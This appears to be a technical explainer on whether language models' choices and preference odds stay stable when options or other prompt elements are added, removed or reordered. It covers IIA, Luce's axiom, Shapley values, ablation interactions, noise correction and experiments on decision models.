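# How stable are a language model's choices when parts of the prompt are added, removed or reordered?

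## What would it mean for a model's preferences to survive a change of prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people increasingly also use the models to choose among options, such as which department should receive a customer's message, which of two essays is better, or which answer to give in an opinion survey. The prompt is the whole text that the model receives, and the model picks one of the options in it. A prompt usually also contains other text, such as instructions, passages or earlier exchanges. Each separable part of the prompt, including each option, is a prompt element, and the options in one prompt make up its option set.

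Models sometimes choose differently when one of these elements changes. Psychologists call a change in choice that comes from the surroundings a context effect, and they have measured such effects in people for half a century. If only the order of the elements changes, the result is called an order effect. It can be hard to tell whether a preference has survived an edit, because a probability can change while the preference behind it stays the same, and some edits should change the preference.

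### How a prompt becomes a choice

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a function that takes any sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer, the program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the function again on the longer sequence.

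The probabilities come from raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who offered twelve models choices between investments, write the conversion as

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Suppose the token "A" has a logit of 2 and "B" a logit of 1. At temperature 1, "A" is about 2.7 times as probable as "B". At 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and at 2 it is 1.6. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. A researcher who compared two prompts at different temperatures would therefore record a change in the strength of preference even if the logits were the same.

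The most direct way to read a choice is to label the options with letters, ask for a letter only, and look at the probabilities of those letters as the next token. In one of Buchanan and Foster's prompts, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so that a letter should follow. Usually one does, though Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters.

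In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the first token of an answer can fail to show which option the model chose. The model may start with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", whose first word is not an option. Or it may write "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article rather than the option. They propose prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's answer ("The correct option is:") and the model continues from there.

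Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so experimenters estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If 60 of 100 answers are A, the estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.05, so another 100 runs of the same prompt could easily give 54 or 66. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this randomness, but on hosted models a little remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. Temperature 0 also hides how strongly the model favors an option, so one with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with 99%.

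Some recent models leave the experimenter fewer controls. In Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) the company warns that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set the temperature or prefill the answer. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model cannot switch off its thinking, the reasoning that it generates before it answers. The choice then depends on a text that the model has itself just produced, and the probability of choosing A becomes an average over all the reasonings r that it might have written:

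P(A | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(A | prompt, r)

Editing the prompt can change the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or the answer it reaches from the same reasoning.

Any element of a prompt can affect any option, with or without reasoning. Today's language models use a mechanism called attention, through which the computation at each token draws on the tokens before it. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a lettered question, the token from which the answer is read attends to the whole list. The logit of "A" therefore comes from a different computation when A has two rivals than when it has one. Within a single prompt, the formula above makes the ratio of P(A) to P(B) depend only on the gap between their two logits, but it doesn't keep that gap the same from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the stability of the gap as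 something to test.

### Four kinds of edit

An experimenter can change the option set, the surrounding text, the earlier questions, or only the order. Any of these edits can be harmless or give the model a good reason to answer differently. A sensible answer should change only in response to new evidence about the options or a new goal. The choice between the two portfolios gives examples.

| Edit | Should change the answer | Should not |
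|---|---|---|
| Option set | Add a portfolio that beats both | Add a portfolio that is worse than both |
| Surrounding text | "The investor needs the money in six months" | A remark about the weather |
| Earlier questions | An exchange that reveals large debts | An unrelated sum and its answer |
| Order only | Swap the two in a list that the prompt describes as an adviser's ranking, best first | Swap the two in a list with no stated order |

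In the top left cell, the model should choose the new portfolio, but that is no reason for the odds between the two old ones to change. Earlier questions are a harder case, because an exchange can contain no facts about the options and still suggest what the asker cares about. Pollsters have long known that question order affects people's answers.

The available options can also carry information. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who is offered an apple from a basket. If the guest can only take the apple or leave it, it is evidently the last one, so the guest leaves it. If a different apple is also on offer, the first is not the last, so the guest can take it without being greedy. The extra option has reversed the guest's choice between the original two for a good reason. Whether an edit to a prompt should change a model's answer therefore depends on what the edit reveals,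 not just on what kind of edit it is.

A single edit can also change several things at once. If an experimenter deletes the first of three options, the second moves up a place and may get a new letter. Both changes matter because models often have a position bias (a tendency to choose whatever is in a certain place) or a label bias (a tendency to choose a certain letter). Researchers therefore use counterbalancing, showing every option equally often in every position. This cancels position bias in the average, but the bias still affects each prompt.

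### Absolute and relative preference

An option's choice probability is an absolute measure of how likely the model is to pick it from everything on offer. Suppose a model chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the experimenter removes C from the prompt. If A and B split C's 0.10 in proportion to their existing probabilities, A rises to 0.60/0.90 = 0.667 and B to 0.30/0.90 = 0.333. Both probabilities have risen, but the model's relative preference between A and B, which is the ratio of their probabilities, is still 2 to 1.

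Researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-odds:

L = ln( P(A) / P(B) )

L is zero when the model is indifferent and positive when it favours A. A shift of 0.69 in L doubles or halves the ratio, whatever the ratio was before. In the example, L is 0.69 both before and after the removal. When one reads the choice from a single letter token, L is the difference between the two letters' logits, divided by the temperature.

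The condition that this model satisfies is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are on offer. Written out for two option sets S and T that both contain A and B, it is

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T)

Regularity is a weaker condition, under which adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. IIA implies regularity, because under IIA a new option takes probability from the existing options in proportion to what each had, so none of them can gain. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, note that any violation of regularity is therefore also a violation of IIA, but that IIA can be violated without violating regularity. The table illustrates this with different probabilities for the pair. In every row, the model started from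 probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three options.

| A and B after C has gone | Ratio | Log-odds | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 and 0.333 | 2.00 | 0.69 | holds | holds |
| 0.64 and 0.36 | 1.78 | 0.58 | fails | holds |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.20 | fails | fails |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.82 | −0.20 | fails | fails |

In the row with 0.55, option A lost probability when C was removed, so putting C back would raise A. The most probable option changes only in the last row, and regularity alone would have ruled that out here. Because C held only 0.10, regularity would have kept A between 0.60 and 0.70, and the ratio between 1.5 and 2.33. Under regularity, the less probability an option held, the less its removal can change the probabilities of the others.

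*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study that put World Values Survey questions to language models, gives an example of the same form. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without the option "not at all important", which had attracted very little probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. These figures illustrate a pattern that the study found repeatedly, and are not averages. The ratio falls from 12 to 5, or the log-odds from 2.48 to 1.61. The change also violates regularity, because "very important" loses nine points when a competing option is removed. "Very important" is still the top answer, so recording only the top answer would miss the change.

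In general, when a model chooses between two options, a given shift in preference changes its choices less if it already strongly prefers one of them. A log-odds shift of 0.69 raises the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 67% if the model starts at indifference, but only from 98.2% to 99.1% if it starts at log-odds of 4. Buchanan and Foster found that their models' rankings of investments were fairly stable but the strength of preference was not, and that this instability showed in the choices only near indifference.

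### Why anyone expected the odds to hold

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed positive strength v and that people choose it in proportion to that strength:

P(A | S) = v(A) / (sum of v over all options in S)

This is Luce's axiom. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 produce the example's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and removing the option with strength 1 produces 0.667 and 0.333. The axiom implies IIA because the sum of the strengths cancels when one probability is divided by another. Teng and colleagues recount that Luce also proved the converse, that such strengths must exist if every option has a positive probability and the ratios are constant. To find them, we can give any one option a strength of 1 and set every other option's strength to its probability divided by that option's probability. Because the ratios are constant, these strengths produce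 the correct probabilities in every option set.

If the axiom is true, a researcher could measure options two at a time and predict the choice from any longer list. It would also make sense to speak of how much somebody likes an option without mentioning the alternatives. Software developers often assume this. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, observe that users of commercial decision models compare an option's probability across requests and act when it passes a threshold, as though the probability depended only on that option.

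Papers differ in what they mean by IIA. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Deviations of rational choice*, treat regularity as its weakest form and Luce's axiom as its strongest. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* uses the term for another consequence of Luce's axiom, that adding an option cannot reverse which of two existing options is more probable. Only the last row of the table violates IIA in this second sense.

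People do not meet these conditions reliably. In the 1970s Amos Tversky showed that adding an option similar to an existing one changes the odds between the original options. Luce then remarked that regularity was the only such axiom that no data had yet contradicted. According to Rath and colleagues, Huber, Payne and Puto soon contradicted it with decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar but better one more popular. Experimenters have since found the same effect in honeybees, frogs and slime moulds. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, shows a reversal close to the one in the worked example. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred one chemical to another by about 2 to 1 when the third option was a neutral liquid. When the third option was a chemical that only about a tenth of the worms preferred, they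 favoured the second chemical over the first by 2 to 1.

Many other decision-makers also break IIA, so a violation alone doesn't show that a language model is defective. Following IIA can sometimes be a mistake. If the added option is nearly a copy of B, it is more reasonable for it to take its share from B than from A, even though this changes the odds between A and B. Teng and colleagues, who designed a system to satisfy Luce's axiom exactly, call the axiom "a requirement, not a law" for this reason.

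## How can the effect of one prompt element be isolated?

An experimenter can measure how one sentence affects a model's choice by comparing two prompts that differ only in that sentence. A remove-one test deletes the sentence from the full prompt. An add-one test inserts it into a bare prompt, which has the question and the options but none of the elements under study. The two tests can give quite different results for the same sentence.

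### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a prompt offers two portfolios, A and B, and can also include either or both of two sentences about the investor, X and Y. The experimenter tries all four versions: neither sentence, X alone, Y alone, and both.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| X only | 0.60 |
| Y only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.55 |

Adding X to the bare prompt raises A's probability by 0.20, but deleting X from the full prompt lowers it by only 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.50. Adding Y to the bare prompt raises the probability by 0.10, but deleting Y from the full prompt also raises it, from 0.55 to 0.60. Both tests are correct, because the effect of X depends on whether Y is present, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction is −0.15, the effect of X with Y present minus its effect without Y (0.05 − 0.20).

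Each test typically misses a different kind of effect. The remove-one test fails when two sentences carry the same fact, for instance that the investor retires in March and that her last working day is in March. Deleting either one changes nothing because the other remains, so the test gives each an effect of zero, even if deleting both would reverse the choice. The add-one test fails when two sentences work only together. "Choose what my sister chose" does nothing without "My sister chose A", and vice versa, so adding either one to the bare prompt has no effect. In that case the remove-one test assigns the whole effect to each sentence, and so counts it twice.

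The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise in 1953, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, it works like this. The experimenter builds up the prompt one element at a time, notes how much each element changes the probability when it comes in, and averages over every possible order of adding:

Shapley value of X = average over all orders of [ P(A) just after adding X − P(A) just before ]

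An experimenter can add two sentences to the prompt in only two orders. X contributes 0.20 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. Y contributes 0.10 or −0.05, so its value is 0.025. The two values sum to 0.15, the change from the bare prompt to the full one, whereas the add-one effects sum to 0.30 and the remove-one effects to zero. The sentences keep their usual places within each prompt regardless of which is added first, so Shapley values don't measure the effect of reordering them.

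The average is not always the most useful figure, since adding X doesn't change the probability by 0.125 in any actual prompt. Someone deciding whether to cut X from a prompt already in use needs the remove-one figure, and someone deciding which single sentence to add to a bare prompt needs the add-one figure. Shapley values are for dividing responsibility among elements when no starting point is special. They also require testing many prompts, because n elements make 2ⁿ possible prompts, which is 8 for three elements, 32 for five and more than a million for twenty. With long prompts, one can only sample some of the orders in which elements could be added and average over those.

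Some interactions appear only on the probability scale, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when the model already strongly prefers one option. Suppose each of two sentences adds 2 to the log-odds of A over B, and A's probability starts at 0.5. The first sentence raises it by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10, although there is no interaction in log-odds. The calculation is therefore worth doing in log-odds as well. In the table above, X adds 0.81 to the log-odds without Y and 0.20 with it, so the interaction appears on both scales.

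An experimenter can avoid shifting the later parts of the prompt by replacing an element instead of deleting it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used 17 edits to test how well models can predict their own behaviour, and three of the edits were replacements. One replaced an instruction to answer in dollars with an instruction to answer in metres. The length and position stay nearly the same, but the result only compares the two instructions with each other and doesn't show what either one does compared with no instruction.

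### Single removals that do not add up

Engineers often test a long prompt by removing its elements one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. The results can be badly misleading when read as a list of what each element contributes. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example.

In the study, a program that scans web applications for security holes raised 91 alarms, of which 70 were real and 21 were false. The language model GLM-4 then checked each alarm and discarded those it classified as false. Its prompt had five elements: a guide to the layout of the pages, a guide to where evidence should appear, a checklist against unsupported inferences, a warning about misleading text, and instructions for abnormal responses. The counts below are calculated from the study's published percentages.

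| Removed from the prompt | False alarms discarded (of 21) | Real alarms discarded (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 16 |
| Layout guide | 11 | 20 |
| Evidence guide | 11 | 18 |
| Warning | 11 | 21 |
| All three of these | 7 | 12 |
| Checklist | 7 | 14 |
| Abnormal-response instructions | 5 | 11 |

Removing the layout guide, the evidence guide or the warning on its own made GLM-4 discard one more false alarm, a gain of 4.8 percentage points in each case. If these effects added up, removing all three would gain 14.3 points, but it lost 14.3 points. Each single removal also made GLM-4 discard more real alarms, while removing all three made it discard fewer. Across all 91 alarms, GLM-4 discarded 26 with the full prompt. Adding up the separate effects predicts 40 discards without the three elements, but GLM-4 discarded 19.

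So removing any one of the three elements made the model discard more alarms, but removing all three made it discard fewer. Testing only single removals would have wrongly suggested that the three together reduce discarding. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the checklist acts as a safety net for the abnormal-response instructions, but their runs can't show this because they never removed those two elements together. They tested seven of the 32 possible prompts, which is enough to prove that there is an interaction but too few to identify which pairs produce it.

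Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these effects, since three repeat runs at temperature 0 gave almost identical totals. The small set of alarms is a bigger worry, because each gain in false alarms is a single alarm. The experiment also used only one model. The effects may well not have the same direction with other prompts.

### Can a model name the element that mattered?

Zeng and colleagues checked whether asking a model which part of the prompt made the difference could replace this testing. They judged the model's answers against the results of a remove-one test. A helper model divided each prompt into three components, and the experimenters deleted each component in turn and ran the shortened prompt. They then paired answers to the full prompt with answers to the shortened one and calculated the share of pairs that disagreed. In a separate conversation, they showed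 the model the prompt and its three components and asked which removal would change its answer most.

One test item is a school arithmetic problem in which a girl and her mother do a 360-piece puzzle. The girl places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. The question is how many hours they will need, but the prompt ends with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 still gave the correct answer, 1 hour, in all five runs.

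| Component removed | Answers in five runs | Share of pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

Opus 4.7 named the instruction that asked for a smaller number, which was the only component whose removal had changed nothing. Its stated reason was that the instruction would push the answer below 1, but it had not done so in any of the five runs.

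The item also shows how much a remove-one test can miss. Nobody can solve the problem without the puzzle size and the speeds. When the experimenters deleted them, the model guessed, and four of its five guesses happened to match the right answer, so the test gave a low score to information that the calculation requires. The instruction to give a smaller number had no effect in the full prompt, but it seems to have had one in the prompt without the request for hours, where one run returned 30 instead of 60. Deleting the instruction from the full prompt could not have revealed this additional interaction.

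Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 81% accuracy on this test, and the average stayed between 79% and 82% when the question was reworded. Guessing among the three components would score above 33% because of how the experimenters handled ties. By default they ran each prompt once, so each removal either changed the answer or didn't, and ties were common. They counted any tied component as correct, so every reply was correct if no removal changed the answer. A fairer baseline is the score from always naming the same letter, which Zeng and colleagues report for three smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.6 points below that baseline, while Qwen3-8B scored 3.0 points above it and GPT-OSS-20B 3.2 points above it. The smaller models therefore showed almost no ability to identify which component mattered, and the 81% is weak evidence that the larger models have much of that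 ability.

Models also mispredict how additions to a prompt will affect their answers. In another experiment, the correct answer to a question about two people's combined weight was 623 pounds. The experimenters added a note that gave one person's recorded weight as a pound less than the problem implied. The note changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs with GPT-5.5, all ten with Gemini 3.1 Pro and three of ten with Opus 4.7. When asked beforehand, all three models said the note would not change their answer.

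Training can improve such predictions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: A", to the end of multiple-choice exam questions. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without the hint, and balanced the set so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. They then trained models to predict whether deleting the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. Before training, Qwen got both parts right for 8.9% of the questions. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it mostly failed by predicting that its answer would stay the same. After training, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's answers, reached 58.1%.

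Li and colleagues take the gap between Qwen and Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internal workings in a way that another model cannot. Zeng and colleagues looked for the same advantage over a wider range of questions and did not find it consistently. Trained versions of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but a trained Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could. The hint task has only one type of element, always in the same place, so the advantage may depend on the task or on the models compared.

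A rise in a self-prediction score can also come from something much duller. Zeng and colleagues gave no credit for replies that their program couldn't read, so a model's score was the share of readable replies, p, multiplied by the quality of those replies, q. Training can raise either factor. To divide up the gain they used a Shapley value with two elements, which works exactly as it did for X and Y:

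Gain from better predictions = (p before + p after) / 2 × (q after − q before)

By this measure, better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's. The rest came from formatting. The evidence so far suggests that a model's account of what influenced it can help researchers choose which element to test first, but they still need to run the test.

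### Why noise looks like instability

Another item from the same benchmark shows how easily a chance difference can be mistaken for an effect. The experimenters asked Opus 4.7 which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse. They then determined the correct answer by running the model five times with each instruction. It refused once with a formatting instruction and never with the other two, so they scored the formatting instruction as correct and gave Opus 4.7 no credit for naming another. But if all three instructions had the same refusal rate of one in fifteen, the fifteen runs would still produce exactly one refusal 38% of the time.

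Averaging the sizes of changes without regard to their direction systematically overstates the effect of an edit, because it counts random variation as change. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.60 on each of many questions, and an experimenter makes an edit that has no effect and runs each prompt 100 times. The random increases and decreases cancel, so the average signed change is close to zero. The average absolute change would still be about 5.5 percentage points, because absolute changes are never negative and can't cancel. Comparing single answers is even worse, because two runs of the same prompt would give different answers 48% of the time.

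Measuring how much the answers vary when nothing changes, and subtracting that from the measured shift, corrects only roughly for noise. When the true shift is large, noise makes the measured shift too big about as often as too small, so it adds almost nothing to the average absolute value, and subtracting it leaves a figure that is too low. The result can also be too high. When Rajput and colleagues simulated data with no true shift, subtracting the absolute noise from the absolute shift still left a positive remainder. In their experiments, the noise also differed from one option set to another, which further complicated the correction.

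Squares are easier to correct, because the variances of independent errors simply add. Rajput and colleagues measured the log-odds between two options before and after adding a third, and ran every option set twice. Let D be the measured shift, and let n₁ and n₂ be the differences between the two runs of the smaller set and between the two runs of the larger set. Their corrected square, which they call the squared excess, is

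y = D² − (n₁² + n₂²) / 2

This works because each measurement can be treated as a true value plus an independent error. D contains one error from each option set, so D² on average equals the square of the true shift plus both error variances. The difference between two runs of the same set contains only their errors, so its square is on average twice that set's error variance. Half the sum of the two sets' squared differences is therefore, on average, the amount to subtract. If the experimenter had first averaged the two runs of each set, the error variance in D would be halved, and the sum would be divided by 4 instead of 2.

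If the measured shift is 0.5 and the repeat differences are 0.3 and 0.1, the squared shift is 0.25 and the correction is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.20, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.45. If the measured shift were only 0.1, with the same repeat differences, the result would be 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. A true square can't be negative, but the experimenter has to keep the negative values when averaging over questions, because dropping them or setting them to zero would bring back the bias that the correction removes. The experimenter should therefore take the square root only after averaging.

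Squaring also discards the direction of the shift, so a separate signed average is needed to show whether the choices moved towards A or B. The errors must be independent too, which they would not be if the company changed its model partway through the experiment. Rajput and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the model version, shuffling all the requests together, and repeating 15,000 of them at the end.

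Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used a different correction, which simulates edits that have no effect. They put meaningless text in front of exam questions and measured the average absolute change in the probability of a correct answer. For each question they collected 20 answers without the added text and two answers with each of ten different texts. To estimate the noise, they randomly resampled only the 20 answers without added text, with replacement (a bootstrap), to make one simulated "before" group and ten simulated "after" groups, and then computed the average absolute change. Any such change must be noise, because all the groups come from the same answers. They averaged the results of 1,000 simulations to get the noise floor and subtracted it from the observed change. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the observed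 change was 4.6 percentage points and the noise floor was 2.2, so nearly half of the apparent instability was noise.

The bootstrap saves compute because it needs no repeat runs of the edited prompts. But it estimates the noise with the added text from the noise without it, which can be wrong if the text makes the answers more erratic. It also underestimates the noise on easy questions. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time will get it right in all 20 of 20 runs more than half the time, and resampling from 20 correct answers can't produce a wrong one. Because the bootstrap subtracts an average from an absolute value, it also has the weakness described above when true shifts are large. Zhang and colleagues therefore present it as a correction for the noise floor, not as an unbiased estimate of the effect.

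For one part of their analysis, they used a correction closer to the squared excess. They split the runs into two halves, estimated the shift from each, and multiplied the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average the product equals the true squared shift.

Using separate halves of the runs also helps researchers estimate how bad the worst cases are, since the largest measured drops are partly due to chance. GPT-5.5's worst tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions had an average drop of 20.6 points, but the bootstrap produced a drop of 10.6 points from edits that had no effect. When Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using one half of the runs and measured the drop in the other half, it was 12.0 points.

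## Does adding an option change the odds between the others?

### The near-copy problem

The best-known argument against Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined a listener who is equally likely to choose a piece of chamber music or a recording of a symphony. If a second recording of the same symphony is added, all three options have the same strength, so Luce's axiom gives each a probability of 1/3. But the extra recording gives the listener no reason to choose chamber music less than half the time. Economists now usually make the argument with commuters, who should be no less likely to drive after the bus company paints half of its red buses blue.

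Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects avoids this result. A person picks a feature, or aspect, that matters to them, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. More important aspects are more likely to be picked, and an aspect that all the remaining options share doesn't affect the choice. Half of the time, Debreu's listener thinks of chamber music and chooses A. The other half of the time, the listener thinks of the symphony, which eliminates A, and then chooses equally often between the two recordings. The probabilities are therefore 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each recording.

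The theories also disagree when A and B are not equally popular. Under Luce's axiom, if A has strength a and B has strength b, adding an exact copy of B gives A a probability of a/(a + 2b) and each version of B a probability of b/(a + 2b). The ratio of A to the original B is still a/b, but the ratio of A to both versions together has halved. Under elimination by aspects, A keeps its old probability p and each version of B gets (1 − p)/2. The ratio of A to the original B has doubled, and the ratio of A to both versions together is unchanged. Halving or doubling a ratio shifts the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69:

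| Theory | Shift in ln( P(A) / P(B) ) | Shift in ln( P(A) / (P(B) + P(copy)) ) |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | +0.69 | 0 |

An experimenter can therefore compare the theories by adding one copy of B and computing the log-odds of A against the original B (the pair log-odds) and against B and its copy together (the family log-odds).

### Adding one option to a decision model

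Rajput and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 as part of a larger study of Jev, a commercial decision model. Jev receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes such models as a fast substitute for chatbots in routine software decisions, such as flagging spam or choosing which tool a program should call. They produce the whole decision in one or a few passes through the network, instead of writing an answer token by token.

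The experimenters pre-registered their hypotheses, questions and analysis before taking any measurements. They made 299,463 calls to a single version of Jev, and the main run cost about seven dollars. Most questions asked which of 77 banking requests, or which of 150 requests to a virtual assistant, a short message expressed. A control set asked for the topic of a news story. For each message, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated most probable in a preliminary run. The experimenters offered A and B alone, then added a third option, and put A before B half the time in every comparison. They measured shifts only on the 647 messages, about a quarter of the total, where Jev had given both A and B at least a 5% probability in the preliminary run.

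The third option was a topic from an unrelated field, a random label from the same set, the label most similar to A, the label most similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. The table gives the results for the banking and assistant messages. The typical shift is the root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared shift), after the noise correction described earlier. A positive signed average means that the odds moved towards the correct label on average.

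| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds | Signed average, option listed last | Signed average, option listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

Identical runs differed by 0.15 to 0.17 on the same scale, and all five kinds of option changed the odds by more than this noise could explain. The unrelated topics and random labels mostly moved the odds in different directions for different messages, so their signed averages are small. Labels similar to B took probability mainly from B, which helped the correct answer. Labels similar to A did not detectably hurt A, and the study does not explain this difference.

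The unrelated topics are the clearest violation of IIA, because the shift can't be defended as a sensible response to overlapping options. On average, these topics received at most 0.1% of the probability. If A has 66% and B has 34%, a log-odds shift of 0.2 moves four or five percentage points from one to the other, far more than the added topic received. One of the original options must therefore have gained probability when the topic was added, which also violates regularity, although Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity separately. *Measuring the Machine* described the same pattern in survey questions, where removing an answer that the model almost never gave changed the odds between the others.

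These shifts seldom changed Jev's top choice. Across all the banking messages, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed it 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 1% when an identical call was repeated. Accuracy stayed at roughly 85%. The shifts matter more to a developer whose program acts only when a probability passes a threshold. A log-odds shift of 0.3 can change a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76.

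The paraphrase result fell between the two theories' predictions. Rajput and colleagues left out the few paraphrases whose wording was closer to A than to B, and computed these average probabilities from the remaining 547 messages. The rows for the theories show the results of applying each theory's formula to the averages from before the option was added.

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
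| Before the addition | 0.66 | 0.34 | |
| Luce's axiom predicts | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The pair log-odds rose by 0.37, about halfway from Luce's prediction of 0 to the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. The family log-odds fell by 0.11, which is 84% of the way from Luce's prediction of −0.69 to the 0 predicted by elimination by aspects. The family log-odds are the better guide to whether the near-copy hurt A, because they stay the same if A loses nothing, however the two wordings divide their share. The pair log-odds depend on that division. Elimination by aspects predicts a pair shift of 0.69 only if the copy takes half of B's old share, and a clumsily worded paraphrase should take less. Jev gave the paraphrases about a third of the family's probability on average, though the paraphrase scored higher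 than the original in a quarter of the messages. Measured by the family log-odds, Jev treated the paraphrase nearly as elimination by aspects predicts, with a small but real loss for A.

### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list from 2 options to 255, keeping A and B in the first two places. When the added options were unrelated, the typical shift in the log-odds of A over B was 0.26 with 4 options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. The shift grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of options and showed no sign of levelling off. A shift of 1 would change a 0.70 probability of choosing A over B to 0.46 or 0.86, depending on its direction.

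Padding with labels from the same set produced smaller shifts, 0.54 with 32 options and 0.80 with 255. The longest of these lists also contained unrelated labels, because the sets have only 77 and 150 labels. Lists of equal length had different effects depending on which labels they contained, which suggests that length is not the only cause. Unrelated padding also pushed the odds towards the wrong label on average, by 0.31 with 255 options, and reduced accuracy from 85% to 81%.

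Adding questions had no such effect. The experimenters put the choice between A and B in the same request as up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions, or with a question about A or B itself. The average probability of A changed by less than 0.0006 in every case. A longer request therefore has little effect on Jev's choice as long as the choice keeps its own list of options. Jev's software may process each question separately. If so, the result can't be extended to chatbots, which compute each answer from text that includes the earlier questions.

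### Why the list changes the odds

Two other models answered the same questions, and the difference between them suggests where the shifts come from. Kev-4B scores each option without the other options in its input, then converts the scores to probabilities. The language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base received the whole list in its prompt, and the experimenters recorded the probability it gave to each option's name. The accuracy figures below come from 283 messages on which A and B were close competitors.

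| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Paraphrase: shift in pair log-odds | 0.00 | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase: shift in family log-odds | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 255, unrelated padding | 58% | 63% | 50% |

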